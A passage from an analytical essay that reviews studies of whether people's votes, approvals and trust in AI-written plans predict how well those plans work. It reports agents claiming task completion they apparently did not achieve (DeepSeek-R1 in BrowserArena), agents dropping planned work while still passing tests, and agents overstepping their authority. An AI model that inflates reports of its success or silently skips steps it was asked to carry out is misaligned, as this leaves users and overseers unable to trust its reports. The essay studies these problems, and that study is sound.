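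As evidence that the plans did differ, Balepur and colleagues sorted each pair into a better and a worse plan by people's results and found that accuracy and time differed clearly between the two groups. But sorting by results creates a gap even between equally good plans. If seven people try each of two plans and both plans have a true success rate of 80%, the plan that comes out ahead will be about 16 percentage points more accurate on average, purely by luck. Sorting the pairs using half of the participants and measuring the gap in the other half would avoid this.

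Balepur and colleagues also report that five separate runs of the fitting program agreed perfectly on which plan in each pair was more helpful. This shows that the program had settled on an answer, but not that seven attempts are enough to get the right one, since five runs on the same thin data can all agree on the same wrong label. The model can also estimate the probability that one plan in a pair is really easier than the other. One could then check how often votes favor the more helpful plan in only the pairs where that probability is above, say, 90%. The data are public, so this wouldn't require new participants. If agreement rose to 70% or 80% on these clearer pairs, votes would look much more useful than they do now. If it stayed near 55%, the case against them would be much stronger.

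### Whether people at least know what suits them

Supporters of votes can also reply that tastes and abilities differ. Imagine that half the participants do best with short plans and half with detailed ones, and that everyone knows which kind suits them. Each person succeeds 90% of the time with the kind that suits her and 70% with the other. Overall, neither plan is better and the votes split evenly, so the agreement rate is at chance. But every vote picked the plan that worked better for the person who cast it, and a developer could use the votes to give each person the kind of plan she prefers.

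Random assignment lets Balepur and colleagues check this. Participants got the plan they had just picked about half the time, and the one they had rejected the rest of the time. In the imaginary case, people would succeed 90% of the time with their chosen plan and 70% of the time with the rejected one. In the real data, participants were about as accurate and took about as long with either plan, in both maths and trivia.

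This test has an advantage over the agreement rates, because it doesn't need a label for the better plan. The noise in those labels therefore can't explain the result. But the test does depend on how much the plans differ. If people pick the plan that is better for them at a rate *a*, and the two plans differ by some gap in accuracy, then

advantage of the chosen plan = (2a − 1) × gap

If two plans differ by 20 points, people who pick the better one 75% of the time would do 10 points better on average with the plan they chose than with the one they rejected. People who pick the better one 59% of the time would do only 3.6 points better, and less than 2 points better if the plans differ by 10.

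The study may not have been able to detect an advantage that small. If the voters made about two thirds of the attempts, in line with their share of the participants, then each domain had roughly 700 attempts with a chosen plan and 700 with a rejected one. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy would then be about 4 points, and somewhat more because the same people answered many questions. The test would have detected people who were good at choosing between clearly different plans, but it could easily have missed people who were only slightly better than chance. It would also have missed good choosers if most pairs of plans were nearly tied.

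The difference could also have shrunk because voters had read both plans moments before they started. Someone who didn't like the plan she was given could follow the other one from memory, which isn't hard when a plan has three steps. Balepur and colleagues did check whether voting affected performance. The third of participants who didn't vote could switch plans partway through but rarely did, and those who stayed with their plan were about as accurate and fast as the voters. This shows that voting didn't make people better or worse overall, but not whether having read both plans made the results with the two plans more alike.

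Even so, the result gives little support to personalising as a remedy. Some participants may still have been good at choosing and others bad, which the average would not show.

### Short questions and older models

Every question in Planorama has one correct answer, so the study is a fair test of whether people can predict which plan will help them reach that answer quickly, but it is poorly suited to studying choices that depend on a user's own goals.

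The 180-second limit also affects which plans are helpful. A step that checks the result uses some of that time and helps only if there is a mistake to catch. In a task that takes an afternoon, or when an agent does the checking, the same step takes up almost none of the user's time. Plans for longer tasks can also go wrong in more ways, which might make the differences between them larger, but it is unknown whether people would find those differences easier to see.

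Participants became faster and more accurate as they answered more questions, and some answered well over a hundred. Their votes might have improved too, because someone who has carried out a hundred plans has seen which kinds don't help. Balepur and colleagues don't report whether this happened, though they could probably find out from their data.

GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, and it was judging plans for questions it had got wrong before the researchers cleaned them up. Its scores of 58.7% and 56.3% are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would judge plans. The finding about people should last longer, since people haven't changed much in two years, though the plans they would be judging have. Stronger models presumably write fewer plans with a plainly wrong step, and the remaining differences may be harder to spot.

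Nobody appears to have repeated Planorama with 2026 models. The nearest study, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), used a model rather than human voters to judge plans. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B, two open-weight models from 2026, wrote plans and carried them out in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to complete chores. A separate model, Gemma-4-26B, scored each plan from 0 to 3 for how well it suited the goal and the setting. The correlation between a plan's score and whether the agent completed the task, calculated separately for several ways of planning, ranged from −0.06 to 0.18. A correlation of 0 means that the score is no guide to success, and 1 means that it is a perfect guide.

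With 134 tasks in each calculation, even 0.18 is barely distinguishable from zero. The averages also suggest that plan scores are a poor guide to success. Qwen's plans scored lowest, at 1.94, when it used a method called search, yet it completed the most tasks with that method, 79%. Part of the reason is that search tries several plans and keeps the best attempt, so it can succeed with mediocre plans. Most of the other averages were between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 3, which leaves little room to separate good plans from bad ones. The correlations also compare plans for different chores, some much harder than others, whereas Planorama compares two plans for the same question. Still, the study suggests that newer models haven't made it easy to tell from a plan's text whether it will work.

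Another 2026 study involved people but compared ways of working instead of pairs of plans. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people do open-ended spreadsheet tasks using an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a plan mode. The participants preferred having the plan mode, but their finished workbooks were not notably different.

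## What people go by when they choose between plans

The votes in Planorama were little better than chance at identifying the more helpful plan, but they partly followed *surface cues*. These are features of a plan's text that can sway a reader's choice without affecting the result.

### Short plans and familiar words

Balepur and colleagues measured five such features. They counted the steps, the average number of words per step, and how many words the plan shared with the question. They also measured lexical diversity, which is the number of different words divided by the total, and readability on the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier text. For each pair of plans, they took the difference on each feature and used linear regression on these differences to predict how the votes split and how far the plans differed in measured helpfulness.

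| Feature | Votes, maths | Helpfulness, maths | Votes, trivia | Helpfulness, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | −0.12* | −0.01 | −0.08* | −0.20* |
| Words per step | −0.02* | 0.00 | −0.04* | −0.07* |
| Overlap with the question | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.30* | 0.41 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.60* | −0.54 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01* |
| Adjusted R² | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

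An asterisk marks a weight with a p-value below 0.05. Votes and helpfulness are on different scales, so the weights for one can't be compared with the weights for the other. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation that the five features explain together, adjusted down for what they would explain by chance. It can be negative when the features explain nothing.

Shorter plans got more votes in both maths and trivia. If the regression predicts a plan's lead in vote share, as its description suggests, each extra step in a maths plan reduced that lead by about 12 points, enough to turn an even vote into 44 to 56. In maths, people also favoured plans that repeat their own wording, such as "find x, find y", which Balepur and colleagues think looks structured. In trivia, they favoured plans that repeat the words of the question, which may reassure readers that the model understood it. Felder and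 colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners and found that they often checked whether an agent had understood the request rather than whether its plan would work.

These five features explain 12% to 14% of the variation in votes, but almost none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and only 5% in trivia. The preference for short plans was partly right in trivia, where plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step helped people more. Trivia plans that were harder to read also helped more, but readability didn't affect votes. Balepur and colleagues say the harder plans probably helped because they were more specific. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, even voters who used all five features perfectly would have picked the better trivia plan only about 57% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the actual majority vote.

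The contrast between votes and helpfulness is probably a little smaller than the table suggests, because the helpfulness measure is noisier than the vote splits and a noisier outcome is harder to predict. In maths, length has a weight of −0.01 with a p-value of 0.92, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so length could still have an effect nearly as large as the one in trivia. The plans also didn't differ much in length, because the models were prompted to use as few steps as they could, so the study can't show how people would choose between a five-step plan and a thirty-step one.

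### Plans that fooled most voters

In the 129 pairs where most voters preferred the less helpful plan, Balepur and colleagues saw three patterns: voters missed flaws that appear only when someone follows the plan, were swayed by attractive wording, and avoided unfamiliar methods.

A basketball problem illustrates the preference for familiar methods. A player scores 345 points in 15 games, and in each game she makes four free throws and five two-point shots. The task is to find how many three-point shots she averages per game. One plan works with totals for all 15 games. Subtracting 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers from 345 leaves 135 points, which is 45 three-point shots, or 3 a game. The other plan first divides the total score by the number of games. She scores 23 points a game, 14 of them from free throws and two-pointers, so the remaining 9 points come from 3 three-point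 shots. Most voters preferred the plan with totals, but its users had an accuracy of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for users of the plan that divides first.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that voters were following the common advice to add up before dividing, though this is a guess. It is easier to see why the plan might go wrong, because it uses larger numbers and people can easily forget to convert 135 points into 45 shots. The paper's summary of the plan skips that step and gives 45 as the result of the subtraction.

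With another pair of plans, careful reading wouldn't have shown voters which one worked better. The question asked which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. Most voters preferred a plan that looks this up in one search over a plan that uses two smaller ones. When one participant tried the single search, the search tool returned an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". Everyone who used the two-search plan got the answer right. The single search failed because of how that search engine handled the query, so the voters might have been right with a different search engine.

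Sometimes the preferred plan's wording caused problems. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan told people to find his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". Most voters preferred the second, but five people who used it searched for that phrase and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which was a flop. People using this plan had an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 1.0 for those using the "major films" plan. In one pair of maths plans, every voter chose a neatly structured plan that gave a wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant last step about rounding.

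These cases show how votes can go wrong, but not how often each cue misleads people, because Balepur and colleagues looked for patterns only in pairs where the vote and the measurement disagreed. Familiar methods and attractive wording may be just as common in the pairs where most voters were right. Some of the 129 disagreements are probably not voter mistakes, because the measured labels are noisy. If the labels are right 79% of the time and the majority vote 59% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for plans 20 points apart, the label is wrong in about 28% of the disagreements, or about 36 of the 129 pairs.

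### Correct steps that people carry out badly

The case that Balepur and colleagues make against checking plans for errors instead of asking for votes rests on 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans, apparently 25 each for people and for the GPT-4o agent in maths and in trivia. They sorted the failures into five types:

- The step was wrong. One plan for finding the average number of branches per foot of tree divided the average number of branches by the average height, which gives a different figure.
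- The step was ambiguous. A plan told people to subtract the spots on Jean's upper torso "to find the spots on her sides". It meant two calculations, but people took it for one.
- The step was right but the person or agent carried it out wrongly. One participant had to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the cost per bracelet and counted six letters.
- The person or agent skipped the step.
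- The person or agent had the right result but copied or entered it wrongly.

For both people and the agent, most failures were of the third type. Suppose two plans each have three correct steps. In the first plan, people get each step right 95% of the time, so 86% of them reach the right answer. The second plan is the same except that one step is fiddly and people get it right only 70% of the time, so 63% reach the right answer. Both plans would pass a check of whether their steps lead to the right answer, although the first is much more helpful.

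This argument has a gap because Balepur and colleagues didn't sort the failures of people who used helpful plans. If most of those failures were slips too, people may usually fail short questions by slipping, whichever plan they use, and slips may not explain why some plans do worse. The researchers had also checked the plans by hand before the study, so wrong steps were probably rarer than in everyday use.

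Planning errors seem to matter more in longer tasks. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) traces 55.8% of the problems in agents' software projects to the planning stage, mostly because the agent overlooked or misread a requirement. In *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, poor planning or losing track of the task caused 21 of one agent's 63 failures, while misreading the screen or carrying out an action badly caused only 2. A reviewer could catch a missing requirement by comparing the plan with the request, but not a problem that arises only once the work is under way. That was the main kind of problem in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), which studied grid puzzles where one model plans and another acts. In 85% of the failed runs, the two models had incompatible views of the puzzle's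 current state.

### What people want from a plan to repair damage

Li and colleagues studied higher-stakes choices between plans for repairing harm that an agent had caused. They had a language model write 775 scenarios, each describing what the agent had done and the state of the computer, including its files, logs and backups. A language model also wrote the recovery plans. In a first round, 20 people with programming skills compared plans and explained their choices, and Li and colleagues drew eight attributes from the explanations. In the main round, 230 people judged 1,130 pairs of plans. They rated both plans from 1 to 5 on each attribute, then chose the one they would want the agent to carry out if the harm had happened to them.

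Li and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how much each attribute mattered with the other seven held fixed. The last column below converts each coefficient into the chance that a person would choose a plan over one that scores one point lower on that attribute and the same on the others.

| Attribute | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.258 | 0.001 | 56% |
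| Focus on the core problem | 0.249 | 0.002 | 56% |
| Avoiding side harms | 0.089 | 0.36 | 52% |
| Communication | 0.086 | 0.23 | 52% |
| Respect for the user's choice | 0.054 | 0.49 | 51% |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | 0.80 | 49% |
| Long-term resolution | −0.082 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | 0.002 | 42% |

Suppose a rater comparing plans for the malicious software update scores cutting the network connection two points higher than wiping the disk on speed and one point higher on focus, but two points lower on comprehensiveness. According to the coefficients, she would choose to cut the connection about 80% of the time. That figure would barely change if she also scored wiping the disk two points higher on likelihood of success.

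The safer conclusion from the regression is that people's success ratings added little to what their ratings of speed, focus and comprehensiveness already predicted, not that people don't care whether a plan works. People probably rate a focused plan as more likely to succeed, and when two ratings rise and fall together, a regression can attribute the effect of both to one of them. In a second analysis, Li and colleagues sorted the scenarios into ten topics and tested, one attribute at a time, whether the attribute mattered more in some topics than in others. Likelihood of success mattered more in nine of the ten, which probably means that it matters in general, since the topics together cover every scenario.

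When choosing between plans, people gave more weight to respect for the user's choice and good communication in scenarios about mental health support, and to speed when the agent was routing city traffic.

Li and colleagues inferred these weights from people's choices instead of asking them what mattered, which seems wise. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as their top reason for wanting help, but it had almost no correlation with their choices, while the effort a task required had a correlation of about 0.6. They ranked urgency only slightly above effort (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18), so the larger error was ranking urgency highly at all.

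Two people judged each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's κ of 0.15 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If κ refers to the final choice and people chose each side about equally often, the two raters agreed on about 57% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 9 points. That is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. If both raters independently sided with a shared consensus equally often, each did so about 69% of the time, and even a perfect model of the consensus would fail to predict nearly a third of individual choices.

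### A reward model trained on these choices

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the 1,130 choices. To test it, they built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on Ubuntu desktops with a limit of 15 or 50 actions. In one task, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. To recover well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access, and share the file in the right channel with an explanation.

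Li and colleagues compared three versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base version worked without a recovery plan. The other two carried out one of ten plans, picked either by the reward model or by GPT-4.1 using a written list of the eight attributes. Thirty people watched videos of the finished runs in pairs and said which agent did better. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The version with the reward model scored 120 points above the base version (equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons) and 45 points above the version with the list (about 56%).

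Some of the 120-point gain may come from having a plan at all, which the base version lacked, rather than from people's votes. A version that carried out one of the ten plans at random would have shown how much. The 45-point difference is a fairer measure of what the reward model added, but it could be due to chance. If the judges' comparisons were split equally among the three pairings, each pairing had about 100, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, the version with the list beat the one with the reward model. They note that the difference is within the margin of error for both kinds of judge.

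Both gains are also measures of human preference. The judges saw what the agent had done and were instructed to count only completed actions, but they were also instructed to favour the faster agent when two outcomes were the same. One judge chose an agent because it sent the same message after 13 seconds instead of 19. A reward model that had learned to favour fast plans would do well under that rule, whether or not it was better at choosing plans that work.

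### When choosing the quick plan makes sense

A preference for fast, narrow plans can be reasonable. Suppose a quick fix takes an hour and works four times out of five, while a thorough one takes five hours and always works. A user who tries the quick fix first, and the thorough one only if that fails, waits two hours on average instead of five. She is right to start with the plan that is less likely to succeed, as long as she will notice a failure and the failure won't make things worse. The household budget doesn't meet the first condition, because the user may never notice that Plan A counted the card bill twice.

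People also have good reasons to value restraint. A thorough plan changes more things, and each change can cause new trouble. One person in the first round, who had worked in the tech industry, disliked a plan that restarted a running system because it might disconnect the people using it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints about agents from Reddit, and many of the kinds of failure it lists are about how the agent behaved, such as exceeding its authority. It also cites earlier research in which users often regretted delegating a task when the agent overstepped its limits, even when they rated the result a success. Someone who has had that experience may reasonably choose the plan that changes less.

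In *RideWay* (2026), judges compare only runs that have already succeeded at the same task and say which one demanded less unnecessary interaction, so they can't accidentally favor a fast run that failed. Someone who votes on plans before they are carried out doesn't yet know which will succeed, so her vote for the faster plan also depends on her guess about whether it will work.

This defence is weaker for Planorama, where voters had to predict accuracy as well as speed, and did no better than chance at predicting accuracy in maths.

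People may pick the faster plan because they reasonably value speed or because they misjudge which plan will succeed. To tell which, researchers would need voters to rate each plan's chance of success, and would need to know how often each plan actually succeeded. Li and colleagues collected such ratings, but nobody carried out the plans in their 1,130 pairs. Balepur and colleagues have results for their plans but asked voters only to choose between them. If people's ratings were accurate and they still picked the faster plan, developers would have good reason to give them that plan. If the ratings were no better than chance, people might be choosing on speed mainly because it is the easiest thing to see.

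## Preferences and approvals when an agent carries out the plan

The votes in Planorama predicted an agent's results about as badly as they predicted people's. Balepur and colleagues had a GPT-4o agent carry out both plans for each question. The plan with more user votes worked better for the agent in 55.3% of the maths pairs and 49.0% of the trivia pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so both are consistent with guessing.

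These voters had said which plan would help them, though, and a plan that helps a person may not help an agent. Even votes that predicted people's results perfectly would have picked the agent's better plan in only 57.3% of the maths pairs and 62.7% of the trivia pairs. The actual votes came close to that rate in maths but fell well short of it in trivia. The trivia shortfall is a little surprising, because voters liked short plans, and shorter trivia plans helped the agent about as much as they helped people.

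The agent was also rigid. It followed the plan one step at a time, using a calculator or a search tool, and had to submit an answer to each step before moving on. Newer agents can usually adjust when a step goes badly, which probably makes the choice between two plans matter less. But a study of whether people can judge plans for an agent has to ask them about the agent.

### Trusting a plan and getting the right result

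In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) analyzed data from 248 people, recruited online, who did six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, in a simulated environment. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and carried it out. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest left everything to the agent. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

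He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covers all the requirements and includes every necessary detail. The agent's original plans were flawed in three tasks and perfect in the other three. They measured *calibrated trust* by giving a person 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.50, which is also what someone would score by trusting all six original plans or none of them.

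People trusted nearly all the plans. The table below covers the 63 people who left everything to the agent. The trust figures for the flawed plans follow from the calibrated trust scores, since a score of 0 on a flawed plan means the person trusted it.

| Task | Quality of the plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Paying off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
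| Booking a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Changing alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a perfect one. Across all four conditions, the Spearman (rank) correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.056, so people hardly noticed plan quality. Quality did affect the result, with a correlation of 0.40 between a plan's quality and whether the agent got the task right.

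The researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their trust against the quality of the plan, which is open to objection because the table shows that the two don't always match. The credit card plan was flawed, yet the agent got that task right 78% of the time, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome and still scored 0. The Japan plan was perfect, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. But scoring trust against the results instead makes little difference. If trust and success were unrelated within each task, these 63 people were right about 53% of the time, and they would have done equally well by trusting every plan.

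He and colleagues also found that calibrated trust correlated strongly with plan quality (0.72). They take this to mean that people calibrate their trust well when the plan is good. But people who trust every plan would score 1 on each perfect plan and 0 on each flawed one, so indiscriminate trust would produce the same correlation.

Being able to edit the plans didn't help much. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. Editing raised that plan's average quality from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but it lowered the quality of the TV repair plan and of all three perfect plans. The perfect plans already had the top score of 5, so editing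 was bound to lower their quality somewhat. But it also reduced the share of correct results in the alarm task, from about 92% to 78%. Across all six tasks, success rates in the four conditions ranged from 47% to 56%, with no significant difference.

Many of the failures occurred when the agent carried out the plan. In 717 cases the agent had a perfect plan to follow, but it failed in 235 of them, nearly always because it filled in a detail wrongly or didn't produce a valid action. Someone who correctly judged these plans to be perfect, and so expected the agent to succeed, would have been wrong in about a third of the cases.

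GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current agent would be unlikely to drop a transaction because it shared a step with another. The participants also had little at stake, since the credit card wasn't theirs and a correct result earned them five pence. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to what happens now. The larger limitation for this question is that nobody compared two plans, and a person who trusts both may still be able to say which is better.

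### Approving a plan is not the same as preferring it

In a plan mode, the user normally sees one plan and decides whether to let the agent start. Her decision depends on what she would lose if the plan failed. Suppose a correct household budget would save her 30 minutes of work, and a wrong one would cost her 5 minutes to undo. If *p* is the chance that the plan works, approving it is worthwhile when

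30 × p > 5 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever *p* is above 14%. If a wrong budget would cost her an hour instead, *p* has to be above 67%. Her approval therefore shows only that she thinks the plan clears some bar, and the bar is low when mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. With the bar at 14%, she would approve a plan with a 20% chance of working as readily as one with a 90% chance. A vote between the two would at least show which she thought was better.

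Developers describe approving plans in this way. Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them with little scrutiny. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because an agent repeatedly asked for confirmation. Limited review can be a sensible use of time, but one practitioner skipped a section of a plan and later lost half an hour during deployment that reading it would have saved.

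Other developers mean nearly the opposite when they approve a plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do and checked it instead of the code. One said he doesn't follow the agent's work line by line: "I just look at the plan". A log of approvals would not distinguish developers like him, for whom approving the plan is the main check, from the practitioner who reads every line of code afterwards and for whom approval is a formality.

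An approval can also mean different things on different projects. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reads and approves every line of code that goes into a larger system, while another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. A third said he usually has to trust the model when he doesn't know a software library, so his approval of a plan that uses such a library would be very weak evidence that the plan is good.

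High approval rates are therefore hard to interpret. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a tool that makes engineers approve a plan of which files to change before it writes any code. When a company put it into use, engineers approved 82% of the plans it managed to produce. Perhaps most of the plans were good, or perhaps engineers approved most plans whatever their quality. Telling which would require separate approval rates for good and bad plans. If people approved plans as indiscriminately as the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted them, they would approve 87% of the good plans and 86% of the bad ones. In a batch where half the plans were good, 50.3% of the approved plans would then be good. The developer would learn almost nothing from the approvals about which plans were good, even though the overall approval rate would be higher than HULA's.

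A developer could get something closer to a preference from revisions. If a user sends a plan back and approves the next version, she has seen both and chosen the second. But she may have approved it only because the agent made the change she asked for, whether or not that change improved the plan. In the alarm task, people's own changes made the result worse.

### Whether the plans that developers like lead to better code

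Liu and colleagues studied 16,991 runs of programming agents in *From Plan to Action* (2026). According to Felder and colleagues' summary, the agents resolved more issues when they had a suitable plan, but did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. A user who approves every plan could therefore get worse results than if she had never turned on plan mode. Liu and colleagues also found that agents often departed from the plan in their instructions, so users can't assume that the plan describes what the agent will do.

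Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. The features were a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks and a way to reorder the bookmarks in a list by hand. Each developer planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, the researchers' tool, which lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and checks so that developers can comment on each. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help.

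The developers liked Waypoint better. On a five-point scale, their willingness to let the agent carry out the plan with no further changes averaged 3.88 with Waypoint and 3.38 with the ordinary mode. Their confidence about the next steps averaged 4.31 with Waypoint and 3.63 with the ordinary mode. After trying both, 15 of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a short quiz about the code and the plan didn't differ significantly between the two modes, and their ratings of how correct the plans were didn't either. The time from seeing the first plan to accepting a final one, including the agent's revisions, averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it.

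All of the code passed the tests, including the code from another 16 runs in which the agent had no plan. These ratings therefore couldn't be correlated with test results, and the study can't show whether developers' judgments of the plans were good or bad.

The tests were also fairly easy to pass because they covered the database and the functions around it but not what users see on the screen. One agent stopped after finishing the server side, without making the web and mobile changes in its plan, and still passed every test. Felder and colleagues therefore also used other measures, including whether the agent had followed the requests developers made during planning that ended up in the accepted plan.

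| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every test of the new feature | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Developers' requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Runs that broke none of the existing tests | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Runs whose code passed a type check | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Average number of test cases the agent added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Average time to implement | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
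| Average cost to implement | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Here the workflow that developers preferred did perform better. The largest gap was in whether agents kept to the plan, at 94% against 61%, and a difference that big is probably not due to chance. A supporter of user feedback could argue that the developers' preference reflected a real difference between the workflows.

But the better results may have little to do with the plans, which the developers rated before seeing any of the implementation. Waypoint also instructs the agent to run each check in the plan during implementation and record the evidence. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the ordinary mode concerned planned tests, a final verification or delivering the work in small stages, and Waypoint's instructions directly address the checking. The same plans might have led to much better results in the ordinary mode if the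 agent had received those instructions.

The comparison is also between two ways of working rather than two plans for the same feature. A test of the developers' judgment would need to have them rate several plans for one feature that is hard enough for some of the implementations to fail. With current coding agents, that probably means a much larger task than adding a trash folder.

The figure of 11 out of 18 is useful on its own, though, because it comes from the kind of plan mode that most developers use. The agents failed to carry out seven of the 18 requests that developers had made and seen accepted into the plan. A developer who assumed the agent had followed the plan would have missed all seven omissions, and the tests wouldn't have revealed them either.

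### People preferred planning but made similar spreadsheets

Participants in the Excel study by Kumar and colleagues also preferred a plan mode to an agent that started work at once, though the results of the two were hard to tell apart. Twelve people created a personal budget and a schedule from scratch, and the other twelve used data to choose a holiday and a film. Everyone did one task with the plan mode and the other with the agent that started at once.

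When participants compared the two tools directly, most favoured the plan mode on nearly every question, including which tool had given the more satisfying result. When they rated each spreadsheet separately, their ratings were nearly the same. Of the 24 participants, 22 were very satisfied with the spreadsheet they had made with the plan mode, and 23 with the one they had made without it. Nineteen said the plan-mode spreadsheet was what they had been aiming for, and 20 said this of the other.

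Pairwise feedback forces people to look for a difference, and it records which result they favour but not by how much. If 24 people are almost equally happy with two results and most lean slightly towards one, a reward model trained on their choices will learn that this one is clearly better. The separate questions were limited too, because they offered only two answers, such as very satisfied or very unsatisfied, and could hardly have picked up a small difference.

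People may have preferred the plan mode because it asked them what they wanted, and probably not mainly because of the plans themselves. Only 10 of the 24 people made any change to the first plan they saw, and only 2 edited it directly. The agent in plan mode asked 99 questions about what people wanted, and they answered 88 of them. They then spent an average of 1.4 turns correcting the finished spreadsheet, compared with 2.2 with the other agent, although the whole task took longer, at 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8. People who tended to give detailed instructions at the start enjoyed the other agent more.

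Kumar and colleagues counted what was in the spreadsheets, such as sheets, charts and categories of spending, and found similar contents. They didn't score the spreadsheets' quality or check whether the formulas were right, so the spreadsheets may not have been equally good. A budget that counted the card bill twice would have had the same features as a correct one. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with no single right answer, which makes people's satisfaction a more reasonable measure here than it would be for an arithmetic problem. The safest reading is that people liked the process better, but the researchers found no matching difference in the features of the spreadsheets they measured.

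### Votes cast after watching the agent

People know more once the agent has finished, and in *Plan-Then-Execute* this helped somewhat. The agent carried out the currency plan but left out one of the two transactions, and He and colleagues then asked people whether they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome. Among those who had left everything to the agent, 48% said no, up from the 11% who had distrusted the plan. That is a large improvement, but about half still trusted a result with a missing transaction.

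*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected votes only after the agents had run. People submitted their own tasks, such as finding the last available train from Cardiff to Barry Docks, and two agents running on randomly chosen models attempted each one on the live web. The user then saw each agent's answer, a record of its steps and an animation of its browser, and voted for the better agent or declared a tie. The researchers kept 109 votes from 98 people.

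To see how consistent such votes are, Anupam and colleagues showed 25 of the tasks to new judges. The majority of the new judges agreed with the original user on 63% of the tasks, and most of the disagreement was about whether to call a tie. With ties left out, the majority matched the original user every time, and individual judges agreed with each other 83% of the time. By comparison, people who compared Li and colleagues' recovery plans before anyone had carried them out agreed with each other about 57% of the time. Leaving out ties removes the closest cases, and the tasks were very different, but people do seem to agree more when they judge finished runs.

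Voters might still agree on the wrong agent, as the voters in Planorama did when all of them chose a maths plan that gave a wrong answer. The ranking from the votes gives some reason for concern, because the winner among the five models was DeepSeek-R1, the only one that couldn't see images of the web pages. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agents 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy notice covers part of the page. DeepSeek-R1 never detected the notice, yet it reported completing 54% of the tasks, far more than any other model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected it every time and reported completing 2.5%. If voters tend to reward an agent that says it has succeeded, DeepSeek-R1 would rank high whether or not it had succeeded.

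This is only a suspicion. The ranking itself is uncertain because the 109 votes were spread over ten pairs of models, about 11 per pair. In the BBC test, Anupam and colleagues counted how often each model reported finishing, not how often it answered correctly. All the models also received a list of the elements on each page, so DeepSeek-R1 may sometimes have found the headlines behind the notice.

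The way votes were counted also hides failures. Users could say that both agents were bad, but Anupam and colleagues discarded those votes because they wanted to measure partial progress. When neither agent found the train, the one that came closer could still win. Nobody independently checked how many of the winning runs had done what the user asked.

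## Ratings and results in coding, study and everyday tasks

Two studies from 2024 had already compared people's preferences with their later performance, one using code suggestions and the other using memory aids. Several newer studies ask people how much AI has helped them and check their answers.

### Code suggestions and memory aids

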